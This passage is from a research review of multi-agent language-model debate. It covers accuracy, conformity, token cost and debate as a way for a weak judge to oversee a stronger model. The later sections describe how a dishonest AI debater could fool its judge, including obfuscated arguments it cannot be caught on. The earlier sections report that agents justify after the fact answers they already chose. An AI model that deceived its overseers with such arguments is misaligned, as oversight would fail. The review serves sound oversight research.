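The differences for Llama were small enough to be due to chance. Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard may be due to the limit of 350 tokens per answer, and is probably not a result of persuasion. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that the same limit had cut off most of Ministral's answers on MMLU, and they raised it to 1,024 tokens for that test only.

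In a further control, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems instead of answers to their own. With Qwen on GSM-Hard, this group's vote scored 63.2%, higher than either of the other groups' votes, so reading about the actual problem had no advantage here. The result doesn't show that any extra text helps, because agents may have picked up useful calculation habits from the unrelated reasoning.

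*Who Convinced Whom?* measured this loss of independence directly. On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, three agents that debated for twelve rounds were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three that revised alone. In the main debates, which lasted three rounds, the final vote was still more accurate than the opening vote, by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma and by a statistically uncertain 0.5 for Llama. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than when they revised alone.

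### Counting corrections and corruptions

Judging a debate requires comparing how often agents correct wrong answers with how often they abandon right ones, but the two rates are easy to misread. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates on hard MMLU questions, Qwen agents corrected 18.9% of wrong answers and abandoned 12.9% of right ones. The researchers call the exchanges constructive because the correction rate is higher, and they attribute the group's poor result to the vote.

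But about 60% of these agents' answers were right. Out of every 100 answers, agents therefore abandoned about 7.7 of the 60 right ones (12.9%) and corrected about 7.6 of the 40 wrong ones (18.9%). The exchanges barely changed overall accuracy, as the martingale theorem would predict.

If agents correct a share *r* of wrong answers and abandon a share *v* of right ones, average accuracy moves towards *r*/(*r* + *v*). For Qwen on these questions, that is 59%, close to the 59.9% its agents reached. On GSM-Hard it is 73%, well above the agents' accuracy, so they were still improving, though agents that revised alone also improved.

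Other counts vary widely by task and model. In Li and colleagues' debates, the majority answer changed from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. But they compared the majority answer before discussion with the one after three revisions, so their counts don't separate the effect of discussion from that of having three more attempts at the question.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tested whether models could tell if source material supported a text. When a debating panel and a single reference model gave different labels, the panel was correct in 54.3% of cases on one dataset, 50.2% on another and 29.6% on a third. The pattern changed with the choice of reference model, so these figures partly reflect differences between models rather than the effect of discussion.

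*SLMJury* (2026) studied debates in which three copies of a small Qwen model judged answers. In 35–40% of cases where the copies disagreed at first, wrong arguments swayed the copy that was right. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.8% for the model alone to 87.0% for the debate. This was partly because the debate stopped at once if all three copies agreed, which protected undisputed right answers.

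### What changes an agent's mind

An agent might change its answer because of an argument or because it is outnumbered. *Who Convinced Whom?* separated these causes by showing agents only part of a message from an agent that disagreed with them. It measured how likely an agent was to adopt the other's answer relative to keeping its own. With Qwen, seeing only the other answer multiplied this ratio by about 1.8, and seeing only the reasoning multiplied it by about 3.7. This shows that agents don't simply count answers, which is direct evidence against the central assumption of Choi and colleagues' model.

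However, agents can be influenced by reasoning without checking it. In another test, the researchers took agents that were about to change their answers and made them answer before writing any reasoning. Among Qwen agents that had read other agents' messages, 65% already gave the answer they would later argue for, compared with 22% of those revising alone. The figures were 52% and 35% for Llama, and 49% and 13% for Gemma. Much of the reasoning that agents write when they change their answers therefore seems to justify a decision they have already made.

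Labels also affected how much influence a text had. Presenting another agent's text as the reader's own earlier answer, without changing a word, made it two to almost four times as influential by the same measure. Describing the other agent as having a strong record on similar questions also increased its influence, much more than calling it a professor did. An agent described as a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than one with no description. Agents can therefore take a source's reliability into account, but they don't have this information in ordinary debate.

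In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) studied seven models from seven providers. Each model first decided separately whether a computer program was correct, then read the others' verdicts with short excerpts of their reasoning. After one exchange, the share of programs on which all seven agreed rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one point. When a model changed its verdict, it moved to the majority's side 96.3% of the time.

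Most of this increase in agreement did not depend on arguments. Asking the models to reconsider without showing them anything from the others produced 79.6% of the increase, and showing them the others' verdicts without reasons produced 91.5%. When Shu instead showed the models random verdicts with stock justifications, 89.5% of the resulting changes followed the displayed majority.

The effect of a second look suggests that many of the early disagreements were careless mistakes. Shu had to drop more than half of the original 600 programs because a model's reply contained no readable verdict. This happened most often on disputed programs, so the results mainly cover the easier ones.

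These findings and the strong effect of reasoning in *Who Convinced Whom?* can both be true because the two studies measured different things. Reasons and verdicts usually support the same answer, so adding reasons to verdicts may change few decisions even if reasons alone are persuasive.

### Strong and weak models in one debate

When different models debate, a weaker one can mislead a stronger one, even though their different mistakes should give them more to correct in each other. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) tested mixed groups and found that debate always lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA. Even groups with more strong models than weak ones did not always gain from discussion. In *SLMJury*, the best mixed team scored 84.5%, 3.3 points below its strongest member alone.

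*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) reports much better results with logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. Agents have to work out each character's role from what the characters say about one another. Three different models each proposed a full solution, then discussed the characters one at a time and revised their solutions after each discussion.

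With four characters, the share of agents with a completely correct solution rose from 35% before the debate to 77% after it. With eight characters, it rose from 23% to 45%. Discussion that left accuracy unchanged on average would not produce gains that large.

Debate suits puzzles like these because an agent can check a proposed solution against every statement and an opponent can point to a specific contradiction. The format also made agents reconsider each character, and the comparison didn't include a group that reconsidered them alone. Some of the gain probably came from weaker agents adopting a stronger agent's solution. Wu and colleagues found that the strongest model in a group limited how well the group could do.

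Even here, agents usually ended with the wrong answer when the majority was wrong. Agents that began a round in a correct majority ended it with the correct answer more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the correct answer in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but in one of the mixed groups the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6%. These rare reversals raised final accuracy more than any other kind of change.

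*Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models held on to their initial beliefs more firmly than other models, and became much more persuasive when other agents could read their thinking. This could raise or lower accuracy, depending on which agent is right.

Mixing models made little difference to what agents concluded on questions of opinion. Qian had groups of two or three agents discuss 50 survey questions. The agents changed their chosen option in only 4.1–5.2% of turns, whether the models in a group came from one family or several. Different models contributed different arguments but kept their positions. Qian suggests giving agents different information or tools instead of different models, but has not tested this.

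### Diverse answers and calibrated confidence

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* accepts the martingale result for ordinary debate and proposes two changes to avoid it, one to the answers a debate starts with and the other to how much each answer counts.

The system samples ten opening responses and selects five that contain as many different answers as possible. This makes a right answer that appears in only one sample more likely to enter the debate. The share of debates that started with at least one right answer rose from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% with Llama 3.1 8B.

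This selection can turn a correct majority into a minority, a possibility the paper's theory leaves out. Suppose seven of the ten samples give the right answer and the other three each give a different wrong one. The five selected must include all three wrong answers, so only two are right. The paper proves that diverse openings help, but only by assuming that more distinct answers never make success less likely. Selecting for diversity helped on most tests but scored 2 points below the vote on MMLU with both models. Natural variation in opening answers was also only very weakly correlated with gains from debate (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

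Weighting answers by confidence has a stronger theoretical justification. If right answers tend to come with higher confidence, and agents give more weight to confident answers, an agent's expected accuracy rises with each round instead of staying flat. In the worked example, suppose that each right answer adds 1.5 to an agent's weight and each wrong one still adds 1. After one round, the average agent is right with probability 0.647 instead of 0.6, and the vote is right with probability 0.738 instead of 0.667.

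Language models are usually overconfident, so the researchers trained them to report a confidence score from 0 to 10 that matched how often they were right. They also rewarded agents for answering correctly after reading other agents' answers and scores, so that they would learn to use those scores. The table compares accuracy in percent for a majority vote, ordinary debate and debate with both changes, using five agents and five rounds.

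| Benchmark | Qwen vote | Qwen debate | Qwen, both changes | Llama vote | Llama debate | Llama, both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.8 | 84.7 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 85.0 | 89.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.8 | 72.7 | 82.8 | 71.8 | 68.8 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag | 76.2 | 69.8 | 78.1 | 68.6 | 66.7 | 68.8 |
| MMLU | 76.4 | 72.7 | 76.9 | 71.1 | 68.0 | 71.3 |
| GPQA | 33.5 | 33.9 | 36.1 | 29.0 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
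| ARC-Challenge (science) | 88.0 | 88.2 | 89.0 | 83.2 | 80.2 | 85.4 |

The changed debate beat the vote on all six benchmarks with both models, by an average of 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama. The gains extended to GPQA and ARC-Challenge, which were not used in training.

Part of the improvement comes from the reward for accurate confidence. A version trained without it, but still trained to choose the best answer from a diverse set, averaged 2.0 points lower than the full method for Qwen and 0.9 lower for Llama.

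The comparison with voting is still uneven, because the debating agents had extra training, more opening samples and four more rounds of answers. A vote could also weight answers by confidence. In the worked example, an immediate vote that gave right answers a weight of 1.5 would be right with probability 0.798 if a coin toss settled ties, compared with 0.738 after discussion. The trained debate would show that discussion itself improves accuracy only if it were more accurate than a confidence-weighted vote over answers from the same trained model.

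## Can a debate with fewer messages do as well?

A debate with fewer messages can usually match the accuracy of all-to-all debate, often with less than half the tokens. Designers save tokens by having each agent read messages from fewer of the others, by using fewer rounds or agents, or by debating only the questions that seem to need it. It is less certain that these smaller debates beat a majority vote that uses the same number of tokens, because most of the experiments don't make that comparison.

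### Reading only the neighbours

A debate's topology is the pattern of which agents read which others. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) reported the first systematic test of sparse topologies. The researchers had six agents debate and varied how many of the others each one read. In the sparsest version, each agent read only its two neighbours in a ring. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy in percent on 100 algebra problems and 100 GSM8K problems, with the share of input tokens saved compared with all-to-all debate.

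| Method | Algebra | Input saved | GSM8K | Input saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reads 5 others (all-to-all) | 64.0 | – | 84.5 | – |
| Each agent reads 4 | 67.5 | 14.6% | 83.5 | 12.7% |
| Each agent reads 3 | 63.0 | 29.2% | 86.5 | 29.1% |
| Each agent reads 2 | 66.0 | 41.5% | 84.5 | 43.6% |
| Majority vote | 60.0 | – | 80.0 | – |

The ring cut the number of messages by 60% but reduced the input by only 42–44%, since agents still had to read the question and the instructions. Accuracy varied by a few points but didn't fall steadily as agents read less, and with 100 questions, chance alone could cause differences of that size.

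A larger test had a similar result. Copies of Mistral 7B judged which of two chatbot replies people had preferred, on 500 examples each for helpfulness and harmlessness. Debate in a ring was about one percentage point more accurate than all-to-all debate on both sets, and it used less than half as many input tokens.

Every version of the debate beat the vote, but the vote was probably a weak baseline. It seems to have used only the six opening answers, while the debating agents went on to revise theirs. For the mathematics tests, Li and colleagues also lowered the temperature to 0.25, which makes a vote less useful because the samples are more alike.

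### Groups that exchange summaries

*GroupDebate* (2024) keeps full discussion within small groups and passes only summaries between them:

1. A program splits the agents into groups at random, and each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent reads the answers of the others in its group and revises its own.
3. A model summarises each group's latest answers.
4. Every agent reads the summaries from all the groups and revises again. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.
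5. After the last round, all the agents vote.

Smaller groups reduce the reading within each group but increase the number of summaries. With the best number of groups, total reading grows as the number of agents to the power of 1.5, so doubling the agents multiplies total reading by about 2.8, compared with about 4 in all-to-all debate.

With six GPT-3.5 agents and four rounds, grouping the agents reduced token use per GSM8K question from 27,590 to 15,823, and accuracy rose from 90% to 92%. On MMLU, token use fell from 37,020 to 18,282 and accuracy rose from 64% to 80%. Some of the saving came from discarding messages from earlier rounds, which the all-to-all agents kept. The 16-point gain on MMLU may be partly due to a weak baseline, because the all-to-all debate scored about the same as the 63.9% that Du and colleagues had measured for a single GPT-3.5 answer.

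A later test of the grouped design was less favourable. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2025) ran it with five copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash. On MMLU, the grouped debate scored 82.6% and used 13,216 tokens per question. A single answer scored 86.8%, and a vote over five samples scored 88.2% with 3,772 tokens. Across six benchmarks, including three with images, the grouped debate used 2.6 to 4.8 times as many tokens as the vote and was less accurate on three of the six.

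### Random peers and chosen peers

Other designers have built controllers that learn which links between agents to keep, or that change the topology during the debate. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (September 2026) compared such controllers with a much simpler rule, in which each of eight agents reads two different peers picked at random in every round.

Across five benchmarks with GPT-4o mini, 14 rounds of random reading averaged 76.9% accuracy. A fixed ring and links learned in advance from practice questions each averaged 76.3%. A controller that changed the topology according to how much the group disagreed averaged 76.5%. All four methods used about 57,000 tokens per question, and differences in accuracy this small could easily be due to chance.

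Stopping early reduced token use much more. Random reading that ended at round three, after the opening answers and two exchanges, averaged 77.3% and used about 12,400 tokens. An adaptive rule, which stopped the debate once the majority answer was stable and disagreement was low, scored about the same but used 18,600 tokens.

Stopping a debate early can lower accuracy. With GPT-4.1, ending at round three lowered the GSM8K score from 96.0% to 91.3%. With the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, short and long debates both scored above 98% on that test, which left almost no room for a difference between them.

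Feng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PEAR*, found that choosing peers carefully does help. Before each round, their program scores possible topologies using the agents' answers and stated confidence. It favours links that carry criticism from a confident agent to an unsure one with a different answer. It also avoids giving more readers to agents that have already persuaded many others, or to agents with low confidence.

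In tests with six models on four benchmarks, five agents each received criticism from two others per round. Debates with chosen links averaged about 75% accuracy, compared with 69% for random peers, 69% for all-to-all debate and 68% for a ring. The two studies may not conflict, because the disagreement-based controller that Wang and colleagues tested responded to the overall level of disagreement, while Feng and colleagues matched particular agents that disagreed. In Feng and colleagues' tests with open models, 68% of the chosen links joined agents with different answers, compared with 50% of the random ones.

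Debate over the chosen links used 32,300 tokens per question, only 12% fewer than the 36,700 for all-to-all debate, so the main benefit was accuracy. Some of the scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen2.5-14B solved only 25.5% of MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, when it answered alone, while the larger Qwen2.5-32B solved 78.4% in *HCP-MAD*. Model size is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The required answer format may have caused many of the failures, and these may have been easy to fix through debate.

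### How errors and corrections spread

Sparse debate might improve accuracy because wrong answers spread more slowly. Li and colleagues tested this on three GSM8K questions by showing an agent two to five sample solutions. Seeing more solutions helped when most of them were right, as they usually are on an easy question, but made the agent much less likely to answer correctly when most were wrong.

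Agents in a sparse debate also take more rounds to agree, as Li and colleagues found. Once all the agents give the same answer, they are very unlikely to change it, so slower agreement leaves more time for a good argument to sway them. If the agents' mistakes also remain more independent, the final vote can cancel more of them out.

Corrections spread more slowly too. Suppose one of six agents in a ring finds the right answer. After one exchange, only its two neighbours have read it. The agent on the opposite side cannot receive it until the third exchange, and only if the agents in between have adopted it and passed it on. In an all-to-all debate, all five other agents would have read it after the first exchange.

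An experiment with unequal agents shows the drawback of this delay. Li and colleagues grouped one GPT-3.5 agent with five copies of the weaker Mistral 7B and asked which of two replies was less harmful. When all five weaker agents could read the stronger one, they improved sharply after one exchange, and the group averaged 67.0%. When only one weaker agent could read it, that agent had to relay what it had learned, so the improvement took two exchanges, and the group averaged 65.8%. A vote scored 64.0%.

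An agent that reads peers at random can miss a correction. If it reads two of seven peers in each exchange, it has a 5/7 chance of not reading a particular peer in one exchange and a 51% chance of never reading that peer directly in the short, two-exchange debates that Wang and colleagues ran. It may still get the same argument from another agent.

In a grouped debate, an agent's correction reaches the other groups only if its own group's summary includes it. When Sun and colleagues ran the grouped design for comparison with their own, the prompt limited each group's summary to 80 words. That leaves little room for the reasoning of an agent that disagrees with the rest of its group.

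### Two agents first, more if they disagree

*HCP-MAD* (April 2026) starts with the smallest possible group and adds agents only when it has to:

1. Two different models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-32B in the main tests, answer separately. If they agree, the system returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning and revises. The debate ends when they agree.
3. The system also ends the debate if it is going nowhere. This happens when the two agents swap answers twice in a row, when both keep their answers unchanged for two rounds while still disagreeing, or when they reach the round limit.
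4. Extra agents then vote. Some answer from scratch and others first read a summary of the debate. The independent answers count for more if they are unanimous.

On MMLU, the two models agreed at once on 80.1% of questions, so these needed no debate. The models were right on 92.2% of them and used 980 tokens on each. Debate settled another 14.3% of questions with 64.3% accuracy, and the extra agents decided the remaining 5.6% with 62.2% accuracy. These harder questions used about 5,700 tokens each when settled by debate and about 6,700 when decided by the extra agents.

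The weakness of this rule is that no debate can correct a wrong answer the two models agree on. By these figures, they agreed on a wrong answer for about 6.3% of all questions, which is nearly half of the system's errors.

Across six benchmarks, the system averaged 82.5% accuracy with 2,137 tokens per question. LLM-Debate with copies of Qwen averaged 79.0% with 6,111 tokens, and a vote over Qwen's answers averaged 78.1% with 1,376 tokens. Much of the advantage seems to come from mixing models. When both agents in the pair used the same model, accuracy on MMLU fell from 86.3% to 82.8%, almost the same as the 82.6% from the vote over Qwen's answers. A vote over both models' answers using the same number of tokens would be a better test, but *HCP-MAD* doesn't report one.

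In the closest test, disputed questions went straight to the extra agents without a debate. Accuracy on MMLU fell to 83.6%, which suggests that the debate helped. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 54.5%, a difference of one question.

This version reportedly used 6,609 tokens per question on MMLU, which is hard to believe. If 80% of questions still stopped after about 980 tokens, the disputed ones would have needed about 29,000 each on average. The figure may cover only the disputed questions.

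### Predicting when a debate will help

A system can also decide whether to debate by looking for signs of doubt in the first answer, without using a second model. Fan and colleagues first measured how often debate made a difference, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and Liang and colleagues' design with opposed roles. On MMLU, debate corrected 6.9% of single answers and turned 4.2% from right to wrong. For the other 89%, it used extra tokens without changing whether the answer was right. On GSM8K, debate corrected 19.1% and made 14.0% wrong.

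Their system, iMAD, tries to pick out the answers that debate would correct:

1. One agent solves the problem, argues for a plausible alternative, and states its confidence in each.
2. A program extracts 41 features from the text, such as hedging words, contrasts, sentence complexity and the type of question.
3. A small neural network turns these features and the stated confidence into a score *p* between 0 and 1. If *p* is below 0.7, the system runs a debate. Otherwise it returns the first answer.

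Fan and colleagues trained the network on two datasets that they did not use for testing. The training labels recorded whether the first answer was right, not whether debate would have corrected it. If *p* is the network's score for the first answer, the main part of the training penalty is −2*p*² ln(1 − *p*) when that answer is wrong and −(1 − *p*)² ln *p* when it is right. Missing an error therefore carries twice the penalty of holding a needless debate. For example, the penalty is 3.7 for a score of 0.9 on a wrong answer and 1.9 for a score of 0.1 on a right one.

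On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the selective system scored 82.0% with 1,300 tokens per question, compared with 81.9% and 4,034 tokens when every question was debated. On MMLU, the selective system scored 89.2% with 1,010 tokens, compared with 89.5% and 3,348 tokens for full debate. The network identified only about half of the MMLU answers that debate would have corrected, partly because wrong answers to short factual questions often sound confident.

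The largest gain was on GSM8K, where the selective system scored 84.8% and debating every question scored 76.4%. But the token counts for that test are inconsistent. The system debated 21.9% of the questions, which, at the average number of tokens per debate, comes to about 750 tokens per question over the whole test. A single answer takes another 618, so the total should be about 1,370, but the reported total is 1,025.

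The selective system also beat a vote over five samples on all six tests while using far fewer tokens. On MedQA, the vote scored 77.3% with 3,482 tokens. However, the default temperature in these experiments was 0, which makes repeated answers nearly identical. If the vote also used that setting, it was unlikely to improve much on a single answer. On one of the image tests, it gained only 0.1 points.

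### A leader that asks for help

The leader-based scheme that Yoa and colleagues published in October 2026 uses the model's token probabilities to decide when the leader needs help. The leader, a single agent, first answers alone. A program then checks the lowest token probability in the final answer and how widely the model spread probability over other possible tokens. If neither measure indicates doubt, the system returns the answer.

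If the leader's confidence is too low, a second agent criticizes the solution and the leader revises it. If its confidence is still too low, a third agent offers hints, and after that a fourth can give expert advice. The program checks the leader's confidence after each revision and stops as soon as it is high enough. The helpers may not give their own answers. Only one of them speaks at a time, so the leader never has to read a whole group's messages.

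On MATH-500 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the leader scored 87.2% with about 1,100 tokens per problem. A three-agent debate scored 74.8% with more than ten times as many tokens, and a vote over seven samples scored 86.4% with nearly five times as many. With GPT-4.1 mini, the leader scored 74.2%, and the debate and the vote each scored 73.8%.

GPT-4.1 mini's scores may understate its ability. Answering alone, it solved 73.0% of MATH-500 but 79.8% of a set of only the hardest MATH problems. The prompt required a plain number, but many MATH answers take other forms, so the grading program may have marked some right answers wrong.

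The leader never gets help when it is confident in a wrong answer. Even when every token in the final answer had a probability of at least 0.99, the answer was wrong 14.5% of the time. Yoa and colleagues accept these errors in exchange for using fewer tokens. They argue that helpers based on the same model are prone to the same errors as the leader and would often endorse the wrong answer. In other cases, the leader accepts a valid criticism but still can't work out the right answer.

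### Cheaper debate or cheaper voting

If a debate with fewer messages matches all-to-all debate while using fewer tokens, all-to-all debate is inefficient, but the smaller debate may still not be worth using. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, sparse debate did about as well as all-to-all debate, and both did worse than a vote over their own opening answers. Each of Wang and colleagues' debates begins with eight answers, but their tables include neither a vote over those answers nor all-to-all debate. Feng and colleagues include a vote, which averaged about 59%, but it used at most 3,100 tokens per question, about a tenth of what their debates used.

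Yoa and colleagues came closest to comparing the methods at equal token use. They ran the leader-based scheme five times on each MATH-500 problem with Gemini 2.0 Flash and took a vote over the five results. This scored 88.0% with 5,400 tokens, while the ordinary seven-sample vote scored 86.4% with 5,200. The difference is 1.6 points, or 8 of the 500 problems. If exactly one of the two methods was right on 10% of the problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points, so this is only weak evidence that the leader-based scheme improves accuracy more than extra samples do.

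A voting system could also ask once and draw more samples only if the first answer looks uncertain, much as ModelSwitch stops when a model's answers agree. In the tests with GPT-4.1 mini on MATH-500, about 22.6% of first answers triggered help. Drawing six more samples for only those problems would take an average of about 2.4 answers per problem (1 + 6 × 0.226) instead of seven.

At about 1,000 tokens per answer, the selective vote would use roughly 2,400 tokens, against 1,800 for the leader-based scheme and 7,300 for the full vote. It would use more if the uncertain problems need longer answers. Most of the leader-based scheme's saving over the full vote therefore comes from not revisiting confident answers, which requires no debate. Measuring what the discussion adds would require an experiment that gives a debate and a vote the same uncertain questions and the same number of tokens.

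## How could debate let a weak judge check a strong model?

Debate could let a weak judge check a strong model because the debaters narrow their disagreement to one small point, and the judge only has to decide that point rather than assess the whole answer. In theory this works even for extremely hard problems, as long as both debaters argue perfectly and the judge gets simple points right. Most objections concern what happens when those conditions aren't met.

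### Why honesty might win

Only one debater can win, so training pushes each towards the strategy that does best against a strong opponent. If lies are harder to tell than to refute, a liar will usually lose to an opponent who exposes the lie. Irving and colleagues therefore hope that training will reach an equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone, and that both will then tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Unlike a lawyer, neither debater has to defend a false position, so both can give the same answer if they think it is right.

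The debate can be short because it follows a single path through the full case for an answer. That case is a tree of arguments, objections and replies, often far too large for anyone to read. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether an opening move is good, but can count the score after two strong players have played the game out. Both players chose the best moves they could find, so one game is evidence about the opening.

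This shortcut requires some unusual rules. Refuting just one of the opponent's points is enough to win, since otherwise the debaters would have to go through the whole tree. A debater who switches answers halfway through should lose. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that human judges may find these rules unintuitive and keep believing a persuasive point after the opponent has refuted a weaker one.

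Some questions are too hard for any short debate to settle. The judge should then reward a debater who says so and can defend that claim. But if the claim is too easy to defend, debaters will learn to say that nothing can be known.

### What a perfect debate could settle

To estimate how much debate could achieve, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, which is the usual definition of a fast program. They then asked which problems the program could settle with help from debaters of unlimited ability:

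- With no help, it can settle the problems it can solve itself. Computer scientists call this class P.
- With one agent that proposes a solution, it can settle problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. This class is NP.
- With a second agent that replies, it can settle questions such as whether a game has a move that wins against every possible response.
- If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, it can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

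PSPACE includes finding the best move in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns, and counting the members of an enormous set. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. In a small invented case, one debater, Alice, falsely claims that there are seven primes below 16. There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The other debater, Bob, challenges her as follows:

1. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. She says four from 0 to 7, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, where there are only two.
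2. Bob points to the range from 8 to 15. Alice now claims two primes from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15.
3. Bob points to the range from 8 to 11, which contains only the prime 11. Alice claims one prime in 8–9 and one in 10–11.
4. Bob points to 8–9. Alice says that 9 is the prime.
5. The judge checks 9, finds that it equals 3 × 3, and declares Bob the winner.

If Alice's total is false, she must also lie about at least one of the two halves. The judge only has to add small numbers and check whether one number is prime. Each challenge halves the range, so a dispute about 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, more than 10³⁰, would take 100 challenges. If Alice tells the truth from the start, Bob has no winning challenge.

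The result assumes that Bob always knows which half contains the lie, which could take an enormous amount of computation for a large range. It also assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge's program makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical training methods to reach all of PSPACE. The result shows that a judge's limited ability does not in itself prevent it from checking a stronger model, but not that a trained model will be honest.

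### Checking one step of a long computation

Cross-examination reaches the disputed point with a single challenge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, describe it for a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that each turn two bits into one. (A bit is a 0 or a 1.) Any computation of a fixed size can be written as a circuit. Everyone knows how the gates are connected, and the debaters disagree about the final output, which Alice says is 0. The debate then runs as follows:

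1. Alice writes down the output of every gate in the circuit.
2. Bob either accepts her work or points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the final output, contradicting her own claim, he can point to that instead.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, then the output that Alice gave for it and the values of its two inputs.
4. If the output doesn't follow from the inputs, or if Alice has contradicted herself, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

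For example, take three gates and the input bits 1, 1, 0 and 1. Gate 1 outputs 1 if the first two bits are both 1. Gate 2 outputs 1 if either of the last two bits is 1. Gate 3 outputs 1 if gates 1 and 2 both do. All three gates should therefore output 1.

To make the final output 0, Alice might write 1, 0, 0. Bob then points to gate 2, and the judge sees that inputs of 0 and 1 should give 1. If Alice writes 1, 1, 0 instead, Bob points to gate 3. She can't avoid a false step, because if every gate followed from its inputs, the final output would be 1. If the correct output were 0 and Alice had filled in every gate correctly, Bob would have no false step to point to.

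Bob's job is to look for errors, and he loses if he points to a correct step. The judge never finds out whether the rest of the computation is right.

### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this method to put a limit on what they call Debate Query Complexity. This is the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, in a debate where the honest side can always win. They prove that for any function computed by a circuit,

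Debate Query Complexity ≤ log₂(circuit size) + 3,

where the circuit size is the number of gates. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to name one gate, and the other three bits are that gate's output and two inputs. For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, about a million, the judge reads at most 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Doubling the circuit adds only one more bit.

The 23 bits measure only what the judge reads. Alice still has to compute and write down more than a million values, and Bob has to find the mistake among them. The definition of Debate Query Complexity doesn't limit the length of the transcript or the debaters' computing power. The saving also depends on the size of the problem. In the three-gate example, the judge reads five bits, one more than the whole input.

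The same technique works for any problem that a debate with a fast judge can settle. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out the judge's own computation on the transcript, and Bob points to one faulty step in it. The judge then checks that step instead of working through the whole debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this method to show that PSPACE/poly contains exactly the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. PSPACE/poly is a version of PSPACE that allows some extra fixed information for each input length.

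No other protocol could do much better. If a judge reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on those already read, there are at most about 2^ℓ different positions it could look at. So if the answer depends on all *n* input bits, the judge must read at least about log₂ *n* bits. Letting the judge choose at random doesn't change this limit much.

A million-bit input needs at least about 20 queries, so the paper's illustration is too optimistic in treating around 20 as enough however complex the problem. The upper limit depends on the size of the judge's circuit. If that size grew with the cube of the input length, the formula would allow up to about 63 queries, which is still very few.

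A human judge has to read and understand sentences rather than bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models are as efficient, and whether this efficiency holds when debaters have limited computing power.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

A dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that the opponent cannot refute in any reasonable time. With limited computing power, an honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say where the argument goes wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) credits Beth Barnes with pointing out this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, when she was working on debate with Paul Christiano.

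For example, suppose Alice claims that a certain 1,000-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two 500-digit primes. Bob knows she is wrong, because fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But the judge only understands division and won't accept such a test. Alice splits all the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and asserts of each range that it contains no factor, which is false for exactly one of them.

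Nobody has published a practical way to factor numbers of that kind and size, so neither Alice nor Bob knows which assertion it is. Bob can only guess, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Even if he guessed right, the range would be far too large for the judge to check, so Alice would divide it again and Bob would have to guess again.

The judge can't simply distrust arguments of this form. If the number were prime, an honest Alice would make the same 1,000 assertions and Bob would have no evidence against any of them, so the two debates would look alike to the judge.

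Cross-examination avoids this problem only when the debaters can write out the whole computation in elementary steps. Bob can then check each step himself. In ordinary arguments, a single step may itself be a hard question.

### Less work for the honest debater

In the original theory, an honest debater might also need far more computing power than any real system has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. For a problem of size 100, a cubic number of steps is one million, while an exponential number, 2¹⁰⁰, is more than 10³⁰. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random, which the original method for checking a long simulation couldn't handle.

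Doubly-efficient debate makes it practical to argue honestly, but for a narrower range of problems. Li and colleagues consider claims that split into *q* sub-claims, each of which splits again, for *d* levels. The method can reduce the number of human judgments to one, but its running time still grows in proportion to *q*^*d*. With 99 sub-claims at each split, there are 970,299 final claims after three levels and about 9.5 billion after five. The method therefore works only when the argument is small enough for the honest debater to go through all of it.

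### Arguments that survive small errors

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, deals with some of those larger arguments. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each sub-claim is true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low.

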